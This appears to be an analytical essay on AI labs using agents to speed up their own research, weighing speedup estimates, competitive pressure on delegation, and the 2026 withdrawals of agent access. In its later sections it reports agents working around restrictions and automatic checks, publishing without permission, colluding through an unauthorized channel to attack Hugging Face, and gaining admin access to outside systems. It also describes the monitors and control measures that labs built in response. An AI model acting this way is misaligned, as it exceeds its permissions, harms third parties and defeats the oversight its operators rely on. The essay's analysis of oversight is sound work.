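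Some review disappears without anyone deciding to drop it. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to a main internal help channel also fell. This removes a bottleneck, as OpenAI says, but a colleague who helps fix an experiment also sees what it is for and may point out that it is a bad idea. An Anthropic employee called each favour now asked of Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration", though they were thinking more of companionship than safety.

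### How much faster research has become

Human review becomes a greater burden only if agents speed research up. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI research will be automated gradually, but experts have long disagreed about this. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a July 2025 workshop held by the center, where some participants saw automated AI research as a possible source of major strategic surprise and others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

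Staff estimates are the most dramatic evidence but also the weakest. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic research employees gave a median estimate that their output with Mythos Preview was about four times what it would have been without AI. By October, staff using the company's most capable internal model claimed about a twelvefold increase, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR, which collected these answers through informal Slack polls and interviews, considered them very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering and one person's speed isn't the same as the company's.

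Amdahl's law shows how both could be right. If some tasks went 12 times as fast and the whole company went twice as fast, those tasks would have made up about 55 percent of the original work. The other 45 percent, still done at its old speed, would now take about nine tenths of the time. That slower part would include review, waiting for computing power, and deciding what to try.

Estimates based on output are a little better. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put Anthropic's figure of an eightfold increase in merged code into several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could get done, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. He presents this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. He also says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

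Anthropic was more cautious about the company as a whole. Its August risk report said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's November assessment gave a higher figure, though Anthropic had largely redacted the most informative evidence in it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

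These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic compared its pace with that of a company without AI, while METR compared it with the past. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 without AI. AI would then make research about 1.7 times as fast, which is still less than double. The true figure is probably a bit higher, since AI was already helping during the earlier period.

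METR also gave reasons to doubt its own estimate. The index it used covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Progress can also speed up for reasons other than agents doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

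In his September 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam accepted that AI was helping to improve AI but estimated that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Each improvement would then lead to another at least as large, without people adding ever more money and chips. Noah Smith, who published the essay, summarizes its other arguments in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* on his blog, Noahpinion. Naam read OpenAI's figures as showing that AI could automate only short chunks of research, and he saw no sign yet that progress was speeding up. Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last and concluded that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

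METR's evidence has weakened Naam's last point. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, but not once Anthropic's unreleased models are on the chart. Outsiders can't test those models. Naam's main claim survives, because a lab can double its speed once and still have a loop far too weak to run away. Several forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, shortened their timelines after the report. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but worried that some were overreacting.

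Even without a runaway loop, a twofold speedup that comes mostly from AI assistance is enough to make human review the slow part. METR had already criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking how much research could accelerate before AI fully automated it. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR now thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised on November 5 that the company would share its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

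### Whether more work has meant more authority

Frontier labs have mostly not let their AI agents choose goals. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote in August. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

Anthropic has some evidence that people should keep these choices for now. It took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only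 about 20 percent of the time. A researcher who always deferred to Claude would therefore replace many of her own good decisions with worse ones. Here the lab is withholding authority that the agent hasn't earned, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Agents have gained authority over methods and over how long they work alone. This is nearly true by definition, since Claude can lead a task only if nobody directs it closely. The share of work it leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, which is fast compared with the adoption of electricity. However, the index doesn't show whether staff started with the tasks where mistakes would do the least harm.

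The figures are least informative about what agents can access. Agents can do a great deal of research with almost no access to anything important. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a person still had to find out whether a high score meant a useful result.

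OpenAI's figures, like Anthropic's index, don't cover what agents have permission to do. OpenAI's agents spent a notably larger share of their effort on monitoring runs in August than in January, but an agent monitoring a run might be allowed only to read its logs, or might also be allowed to stop it.

An engineer at Anthropic can still reject any change, just as she could in 2024. But if she merges eight times as much code and spends the same total time reading it, each line gets an eighth of the attention. Claude then decides more of what ends up in the codebase, and a record of permissions would not show this because her formal power is the same. Some of this shift may be deserved, because Claude's code has improved and staff correct it less often. But the extra volume would leave more decisions to Claude even if its code had not improved.

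OpenAI's next target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says would work under human supervision. Fortune (2026) says the system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. If Fortune is right, OpenAI would be handing the system some of the choices that it now says people make.

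## How competition affects the authority that labs grant

A lab with no rivals would still save time by checking its agents less. Competition adds to the pressure to check less, because a rival may get ahead while the lab is checking. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

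Applied to agents, the argument is that a lab gains an advantage by giving them standing access to its cluster, because they can then fix faults at night and try more ideas each week. That lab releases a better model sooner than a lab whose agents must wait for a person before touching anything important. It wins customers and spends the money on more chips. The cautious lab must then grant its agents the same access or fall further behind.

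The effect of competition depends on how much a lab gains from giving its agents broad authority, which is less than it gains from using agents at all. Suppose an engineer's training job is running at half speed. If her agent finds the fault at ten in the evening and has to wait until eight in the morning for permission to restart the job, the job loses five hours of progress, or about 0.3 percent of a two-month run. If something similar happened every night, the run would lose about a fifth of its progress, which few labs would accept. But a lab could pay somebody to be on call at night, which would cost far less than a fifth of a training run.

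### When broad delegation pays

Let *g* be what a lab gains by delegating broadly instead of narrowly. Let *q* be the added chance of a serious incident, *C* the total cost of that incident to everybody, and *k* the share of the cost that the lab itself bears. A lab that cares only about its own average gains and losses will delegate broadly when

*g* > *q* · *k* · *C*

As an illustration, suppose that *g* is $10 million, *q* is 0.05 and *C* is $1 billion. Nobody has measured the real values. If the lab bears a tenth of the cost (*k* = 0.1), its expected loss is $5 million and broad delegation is profitable. If it bears half (*k* = 0.5), its expected loss is $25 million and broad delegation is unprofitable. The lab breaks even at *k* = 0.2. The total expected harm is $50 million in both cases, so at *k* = 0.1 the lab expects to gain $5 million while other people expect to lose $45 million.

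Competition works through *g*. Suppose there are two labs, and the whole gain consists of customers that one takes from the other. With *k* at 0.1, and leaving out any harm that a rival's incidents do to the lab, the lab's expected results are:

| | Rival delegates narrowly | Rival delegates broadly |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab delegates narrowly** | 0 | −10 |
| **Lab delegates broadly** | +5 | −5 |

The lab is better off by 5 if it delegates broadly, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both delegate broadly and each loses 5, although both would be better off staying narrow. With *k* at 0.5, the bottom row becomes −15 and −25, and both labs stay narrow without any agreement. The table makes the race look more futile than it probably is, because some of the real gain would come from better research and not from a rival's customers.

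A lab can also change *q*, the added chance of an incident. If backups and monitors cut it from 0.05 to 0.005, the expected loss at *k* = 0.5 falls to 2.5, and broad delegation is worthwhile again. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably welcome that, since the lab would be delegating more because it had improved its controls.

However, liability can't cost a company more than it has. If the lab is worth 150 and the incident costs 1,000, *k* can't exceed 0.15, so the expected loss is at most 7.5 and broad delegation pays even if a court holds the lab responsible for the full cost. Narayanan and Kapoor concede a version of this in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, writing that a careless company's eventual bankruptcy is little consolation if the company is so powerful that it might take civilization down with it. They regard this mainly as a reason to prevent such concentrations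 of power.

### How earlier races ended

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, citing examples such as American garment factories, meatpacking plants, steamboats, mines and early aviation. In each case, they argue, companies could push the cost of poor safety onto customers and workers, who had trouble judging how safe a product or workplace was. Regulators then ended the race by making companies bear that cost through inspections, liability or labelling, which raised *k* in the notation above.

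Their modern example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars conservatively and has the best safety results. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, which they attribute largely to the loss of its licence. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla has also been aggressive, and when they wrote in April 2025, it faced unresolved lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. They believe that safety helped cause these results. Four companies are a small sample for inferring a cause, and Waymo differs from the others in more than caution. But the mechanism is plausible, because a crash on a public road is visible, people know whose car it was, and a regulator can take away the company's permission to drive.

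Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where TikTok's success pressed other companies to fill their feeds with algorithmic recommendations. Critics blame those algorithms for many social ills, but researchers still dispute how much harm they do. Market forces didn't fix the problem, and regulators were slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference partly by how hard it is to trace the harm to a product. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

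In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they worry less about races to develop AI methods than about races to deploy AI applications. That distinction is harder to draw when a lab uses its agents to build its next model. They propose regulating AI sector by sector, but so far such regulation does not cover a lab's own computing cluster.

### Who pays for an internal agent's mistakes

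The share of the harm that falls on the lab, *k*, depends on the mistake. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview ended other people's evaluations across Anthropic, nearly all the harm fell on Anthropic itself, so *k* was close to 1 and the company had a strong reason to prevent a repeat even without a regulator. Most mistakes a coding agent could make in routine work probably also harm mainly the lab that runs it, which helps explain why labs that compete hard still pay for monitors.

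Damage to a company outside the lab is also fairly easy to assign. According to *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter* (The Indian Express), OpenAI's models spent four days in July attacking Hugging Face and Modal Labs before the attack was contained. OpenAI has since faced investigators, a lawsuit from California and interruptions to its own training. Anthropic's chief executive calls the economic damage minimal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). If he is right, OpenAI has probably borne most of the total cost itself. But he also fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. No lab could pay for that, so *k* would shrink as *C* became enormous.

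The third kind of harm, which most resembles the harm from social media, would reach the public through the next model. For example, if the engineer's agent skips some of the training data, customers may get slightly worse answers for months, and nobody, including the lab, may ever trace them to the agent's shortcut. The lab loses some business, but most of the harm falls on the public.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing the mistakes. The victim of the Hugging Face attack had its own reason to disclose it, but the public knows about the evaluations that Mythos ended because Anthropic chose to publish what happened. California's reporting rules would not cover most such cases. Until a court rules on who is liable when a lab's internal agent harms another company, a lab can only guess at its *k* for that kind of harm, and may underestimate it when in a hurry.

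### Pledges that depend on rivals

The clearest sign of competition in the labs' own documents is a change in Anthropic's safety policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. That commitment did not depend on what other labs did. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped it. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

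The policy now has two sets of measures. Anthropic plans to carry out the first whatever other companies do. The second describes what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic says it can't commit to that set alone. It has promised to follow these industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, notes that the old policy presented some of them as Anthropic's own commitments.

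Anthropic's reason differs from the one in the condition above because it concerns the total risk to society, not the lab's own losses. If a careful lab stops and a careless one carries on, the careless lab sets the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Suppose a lab that cares about everybody's losses (*k* = 1) delegates narrowly, which lowers the chance of an incident by 0.05, but its rival grows as a result and adds a 0.045 chance of its own. The lab's restraint then reduces the expected harm by 5 instead of 50, which is less than the 10 it gave up, so even an unselfish lab might decide to delegate broadly. The weak point is the 0.045, because the lab has to estimate it and has an interest in estimating high.

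The reasoning is also much less persuasive for internal permissions than for a pause in training. If an agent with too much access deletes a lab's checkpoints, the lab can't argue that a rival would have caused the same loss. Requiring approval before an agent uses an administrator's login slows a lab somewhat, but it doesn't give a rival the lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says that a world where one developer pauses and weaker ones move ahead "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The change is therefore evidence that expecting competition can lead a lab to loosen a pledge, but not that Anthropic ever had to choose between keeping its pledge and keeping up with competitors.

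Holden Karnofsky led the development of the new version. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views, Karnofsky (2026) argues that people had read the old pledge as firmer than it was. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. This is a fair point about the wording, but it also means that the pledge had from the start depended on what rivals did, and that many people outside Anthropic hadn't noticed.

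OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Because the clause is triggered by a public release, it wouldn't apply if a rival quietly gave its own agents free use of its computing cluster.

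### Calls to slow down together

Many leaders of AI labs have asked for a way to slow down, which one wouldn't expect if competition simply drove labs to delegate as fast as they could. Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao are among those who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which calls on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

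The letter doesn't call for a pause, and its signers disagree about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI lab, would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily.

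The letter is evidence both for and against the race argument. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote in his comment that by default it is in the interest of companies and countries to "push the accelerator all the way down", according to The Indian Express. People inside the labs evidently feel this pressure. But several signatories have enough authority to narrow what their own lab's agents may do as soon as next week, without a treaty or government action, and the letter contains no request that they do so.

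Amodei's essay, published on September 12, went further. He wrote that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, and that commercial incentives make the risks worse. Under his plan, Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did, but common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, and later among governments. He noted that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.

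Anthropic had explained in June that it wouldn't simply stop because a pause by one lab would change who the front-runner was without producing the wider deliberation it thinks is missing. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so verifiably, but warned that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos. An agent's permissions are even easier to conceal. A large training run uses thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, whereas a permission is a line in a settings file that only someone with access to the lab's systems could check. Embedded evaluators might be able to check it, if their terms allow.

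Besides matching the pledge on evaluators, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a public offering while xAI had raised $20 billion to build faster. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto lists marketing ahead of the offering as one reading of Amodei's essay, though he chooses to take the essay at face value. A promise to slow down if everyone else does requires nothing of a company until the others slow down, so these replies are weak evidence of how either company would behave under pressure.

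Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed with Amodei. He argued that each lab already has good reason to be careful, because people won't use agents that don't do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026). He added that companies face "significant liability" for harm (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). In effect, he claimed that *k* is already high. His evidence was that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security, without asking rivals to do the same.

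The Muse delay is good evidence that a lab can hold back a product while other labs carry on, although we have only Meta's account of the reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite it to support their view that the market often rewards care, though Zuckerberg's argument is about products. A customer can drop an assistant that ignores her instructions. She never deals with the agent that restarts Meta's training jobs, so she can't respond to its having too much access by switching to a competitor. Zuckerberg's point about liability also applies to internal agents, but only where somebody can trace the harm.

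Zuckerberg also said that Meta was committing a significant majority of its computing power to serving people instead of racing toward recursive self-improvement, and that other labs could do the same. This use of computing power would affect delegation more directly than a delayed release would, because a lab that spends less on automating its own research gains less from giving its research agents broad authority, which lowers *g* in the condition.

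### Inside the labs

The last two sections are almost entirely about what labs train and release. Evidence that competition changes what agents are allowed to do inside a lab is limited and indirect. The most specific evidence is in Anthropic's policy.

The July version covers AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects this to apply first to systems used inside major AI companies, which might tamper with how their successors are trained. Its recommendations for the industry include dividing up internal systems so that no model has access to too much, restricting what models do, monitoring them and reviewing their code. These measures limit authority in the sense used here, and they are among those that Anthropic won't promise to keep regardless of what its rivals do.

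Anthropic also says that it expects to keep meeting this recommendation. It doesn't guarantee this because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests, and it doesn't cite competition as a reason. For AI that can automate research, it plans to log and analyse all critical development activity inside the company, whatever other labs do. So the policy would allow a lab under pressure to loosen its agents' limits, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has loosened any.

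Anthropic's one-day review of Mythos and its switch to auto mode by default are consistent with the race argument but don't confirm it. A lab with no rivals might have done both because its engineers wanted a better tool and were tired of approving actions by hand. Testing the argument would require a dated record of permission changes to compare with rivals' releases. The argument would have real support if labs tended to widen their agents' access in the weeks after a competitor pulled ahead, and not after their own agents had done well. METR's staff at Anthropic may be able to compile such a record.

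Competition could also affect permissions by putting pressure on staff. A lab that fears falling behind might tell its engineers to use AI more, and the effect would depend on whether it measured use or output. An engineer can meet a usage target while approving every step her agent takes, but the quickest way to meet an output target is to read less of what the agent writes.

Anthropic says that it doesn't reward people for how many lines of code they write, and that they produce more because the tools let them. Even if so, an engineer who reads everything carefully may feel pressure to review less after noticing that a colleague is merging several times as much code. Defaults also encourage less review. Once auto mode is standard across the company, an engineer who wants to approve each step has to opt out.

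OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. That target concerns what the system can do, so OpenAI could meet it while keeping the system's permissions narrow. But OpenAI chose the date before the system existed, so the date can't reflect how reliable the system has proved. A team that is behind schedule in early 2028 will have a reason to give its agents more freedom than their record justifies, even if no competitor is close.

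## Whether labs take authority back

The harm from giving agents too much authority depends partly on how quickly a lab can take some back. Narayanan and Kapoor expect an organization to shut down a misbehaving system at once and redesign it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each restricted more than once what their own models could do, and those cases are the best evidence so far on whether labs behave that way.

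### OpenAI's long-running model

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old claim in geometry about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. The company had trained the model to work alone for very long periods. Staff could use it only to a limited extent and under monitoring.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. OpenAI found that this model often kept trying and sometimes got past the restriction. In one experiment, it was told to post its results only on Slack, but it also published them on a public code-sharing site, as specified in the rules of the contest it was working on. On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When an automatic check blocked it, it worked around the check and told the user that it was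 doing so. OpenAI's tests had caught none of this behaviour beforehand, and the company paused access to the model.

However, OpenAI couldn't take back the published experiment, which introduced a good new method for training a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it. Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest, also built on the method and credited it. Nobody was harmed, but it would have been serious if the model had published a customer's data.

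Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep following its instructions during long jobs, since its models had tended to forget them. It gave staff a better view of what the model had done in a session. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging one action at a time, and that can pause the session and alert the user. This addresses a weakness of step-by-step approval, because even a careful engineer could approve each command without noticing where the sequence is leading.

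OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards for these failures, and a replayed model doesn't always repeat what it did the first time. "Low severity" also understates some of the misses. In one, the model issued a command to end every program it had permission to end on a machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. In another, it tried for no good reason to get into other OpenAI employees' machines.

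OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it described these events on July 20, and it had seen no serious circumvention in that time. This sequence closely matches what Narayanan and Kapoor predict. The lab began with narrow access, found that the model could not be trusted with it, withdrew it, redesigned the safeguards and then restored limited access. OpenAI did not publish the dates of the pause, who ordered it or how much work it interrupted, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly the company acted or how much it sacrificed.

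Users can also let the model continue if they think the monitor has raised a false alarm. OpenAI deliberately made the safeguards conservative at first and has been tuning them to interrupt less. Some tuning is sensible, because people stop reading alarms that are usually false. But it is hard to reduce both interruptions and missed failures, and OpenAI has published no figures for either.

### The other withdrawals of 2026

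Most of the other withdrawals concerned how labs train, test or release models, and only a few affected what an agent may do in an engineer's daily work. The company made the decision itself each time.

| Decided by | What it withdrew | Concerns | Trigger | Duration | What returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Frontier models' ability to run code or use internet tools in research clusters | Testing and research runs | Attack on Hugging Face | Limited code execution back "fairly quickly", the rest case by case | Some work, under stricter isolation |
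| OpenAI, August | Work on Astra that fell short of new security rules | Training and testing | Signs that Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity | Many workloads still paused on August 18 | Workloads one at a time; public release in early September |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Training | The attack and the signs about Astra | Two weeks | Training; the largest planned run was still on hold on August 26 |
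| Anthropic, from July | Some cybersecurity evaluations before release, and higher-risk training environments | Testing and training | Claude models reached real systems during tests | Temporary | Evaluations under tighter rules |
| OpenAI, September | Training and tool use for its most capable models | Training, testing and daily work | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days | Training and internal use, with training cut off from the internet |
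| OpenAI, September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release | Worse results in safety tests | Overtaken by a newer model | GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17 |
| Anthropic, October | Live web access in internal evaluations, and some use of web tools | Testing and daily work | Claude worked around limits on websites | No end date announced | New systems that block such actions |

The withdrawals in July and August affected much of OpenAI's research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or reaching the internet, then reviewed each workload separately before letting it resume. Work on Astra had to meet a stricter standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had already told the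 Black Hat security conference that they were slowing down tests while they improved security. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued during the two-week pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Anthropic initially took a different position, saying on August 14 that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later, Mills and Sabin's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had paused some training. The pause may be consistent with the earlier statement because it covered only certain training environments, but that statement gave outsiders a poor idea of what was happening.

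Anthropic described what led it to halt training in its stock market filing, which NDTV summarizes in *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In cybersecurity tests run with an outside partner, an error left the test environment connected to the internet, although the instructions specified no web access. Four models reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one of them, given an impossible task, gained administrator access to a third party's system, where it changed settings and saw someone's personal data. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to evade oversight.

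The same filing mentions that Anthropic delayed the pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) of a new base model by more than a month. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model and its intellectual property from theft, so the delay isn't evidence of a lab taking authority back from an agent, though some headlines treat it as another safety pause.

OpenAI's September pause in model training lasted 11 days. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the pause hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer, which made that behavior look like the cause. OpenAI later attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day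 pause over security concerns*, the company said it resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference (its own running of the models) on October 1. Training resumed without internet access.

OpenAI's decision to postpone the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't appear to have taken authority away from an agent inside the company, since OpenAI hasn't described any change to what staff could do with the model. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted more time to meet its safety criteria. Seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

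Anthropic's October restrictions are the easiest to compare with the engineer and her slow training job, because they followed from ordinary work. One of its researchers was using Claude for an internal statistics project. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Reportedly Accessed Paywalled Georgia Election Data Ahead of Midterms*, Claude found a way to query a database of vote totals that the state of Georgia normally charges for, though nobody had told it to avoid the fee. The data contained no individual voter records. In *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Southern (2026) reports that Anthropic found similar behaviour elsewhere, including cases in which Claude had submitted real forms on websites.

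Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for internal evaluations, limiting the tools that fetch web pages, and adding systems to block such actions. In Anthropic's tests, these systems stopped every case in its report, though here too the lab was testing a safeguard on the cases that had inspired it. Anthropic narrowed what its agents could reach rather than suspending a model until a better one was available. Restrictions like these get less news coverage than a pause, but they last longer, since a new model would presumably start with the same limits as the old one.

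### Warning signs before the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of how long a lab can take to withdraw access. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. Instead, about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized channel and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's investigation, cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). The dates below come from the account OpenAI published on August 26, except for the June 27 alert, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* took from the longer technical report.

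| Date, 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the unauthorized channel, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to the agents and decided that the evaluation could go on |
| July 5 | After an outage, security staff opened an incident, removed credentials and blocked a route the agents had used |
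| July 8 | OpenAI finished rebuilding the affected service; agents regained internet access the same day |
| July 11–12 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had been the victim of an attack |
| July 19 | Another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

The break-in therefore came about six weeks after the first observation and two weeks after the June alert. OpenAI began stopping its own agents a week after the attack started, and by then Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while its technical report, published the same day, used "could have". "Should have" is easier to defend, because on June 27 somebody looked at agents that were moving through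 the network and chose to leave them running.

The on-call staff have a reasonable defence. They were running a test that asked agents to break into software, so it was meant to produce some alarming activity, and they may have known nothing about what another team had seen in May. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't understand how much the agents were communicating. The company had the information but had not given it to the people who could stop the run.

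The events of July 5 cast more doubt on the claim that labs can take authority back, because OpenAI took some back that day and its agents had new access within three days. Security staff removed the agents' credentials, blocked a known route and had the service rebuilt, which also happened to wipe out the agents' channel. But OpenAI had treated the problem as a fault in one service, when the problem was what its models would do to finish a task, and the models hadn't changed. If a lab takes away a login without asking how the agent got it, the agent may just find another way to get access.

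The agents also had less supervision than OpenAI's coding agents. OpenAI was already monitoring a significant majority of its internal coding agents by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It didn't run those monitors on these evaluations or add most of the other protections that customers' versions have. In a later test, a model was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding program. The attack therefore doesn't show that an agent fixing a training job was about to do the same. But the result also shows that an agent's good conduct can depend heavily on its setting, so a lab that judged a model by its daily work would have learned little about how it would behave in such a test.

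OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible but rather favorable, because the company improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack. Monitors without those improvements might have done worse.

OpenAI has since changed its rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This small policy change is a large improvement over June 27, when the evaluation continued unless somebody found a reason to stop it. The new rule still applies only if the system rates the alert as severe.

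The company also has a central switch, Control Room, that halts research jobs within 35 seconds of a decision, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A faster switch would not have shortened the delay in July, which came from the two weeks before anyone decided, so the monitor matters more than the switch. The monitor seems to have worked in September, when it caught the research model that had reached the internet. Counting back 11 days from October 1 puts the start of the pause on September 20, the day the model got out. OpenAI had taken weeks to react in July, so it apparently learned something in between.

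### Costs and limits of the withdrawals

Some of these decisions put a real burden on the labs. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring adds roughly a fifth to the computing used by the models it watches, though this varies a lot by type of work, and computing is what labs are shortest of. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, just as it was preparing to sell them shares. Companies preparing to sell shares have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong, so the warning isn't proof of large losses. Still, a lab that only wanted to look careful could have found less disruptive ways than halting the training of its best models.

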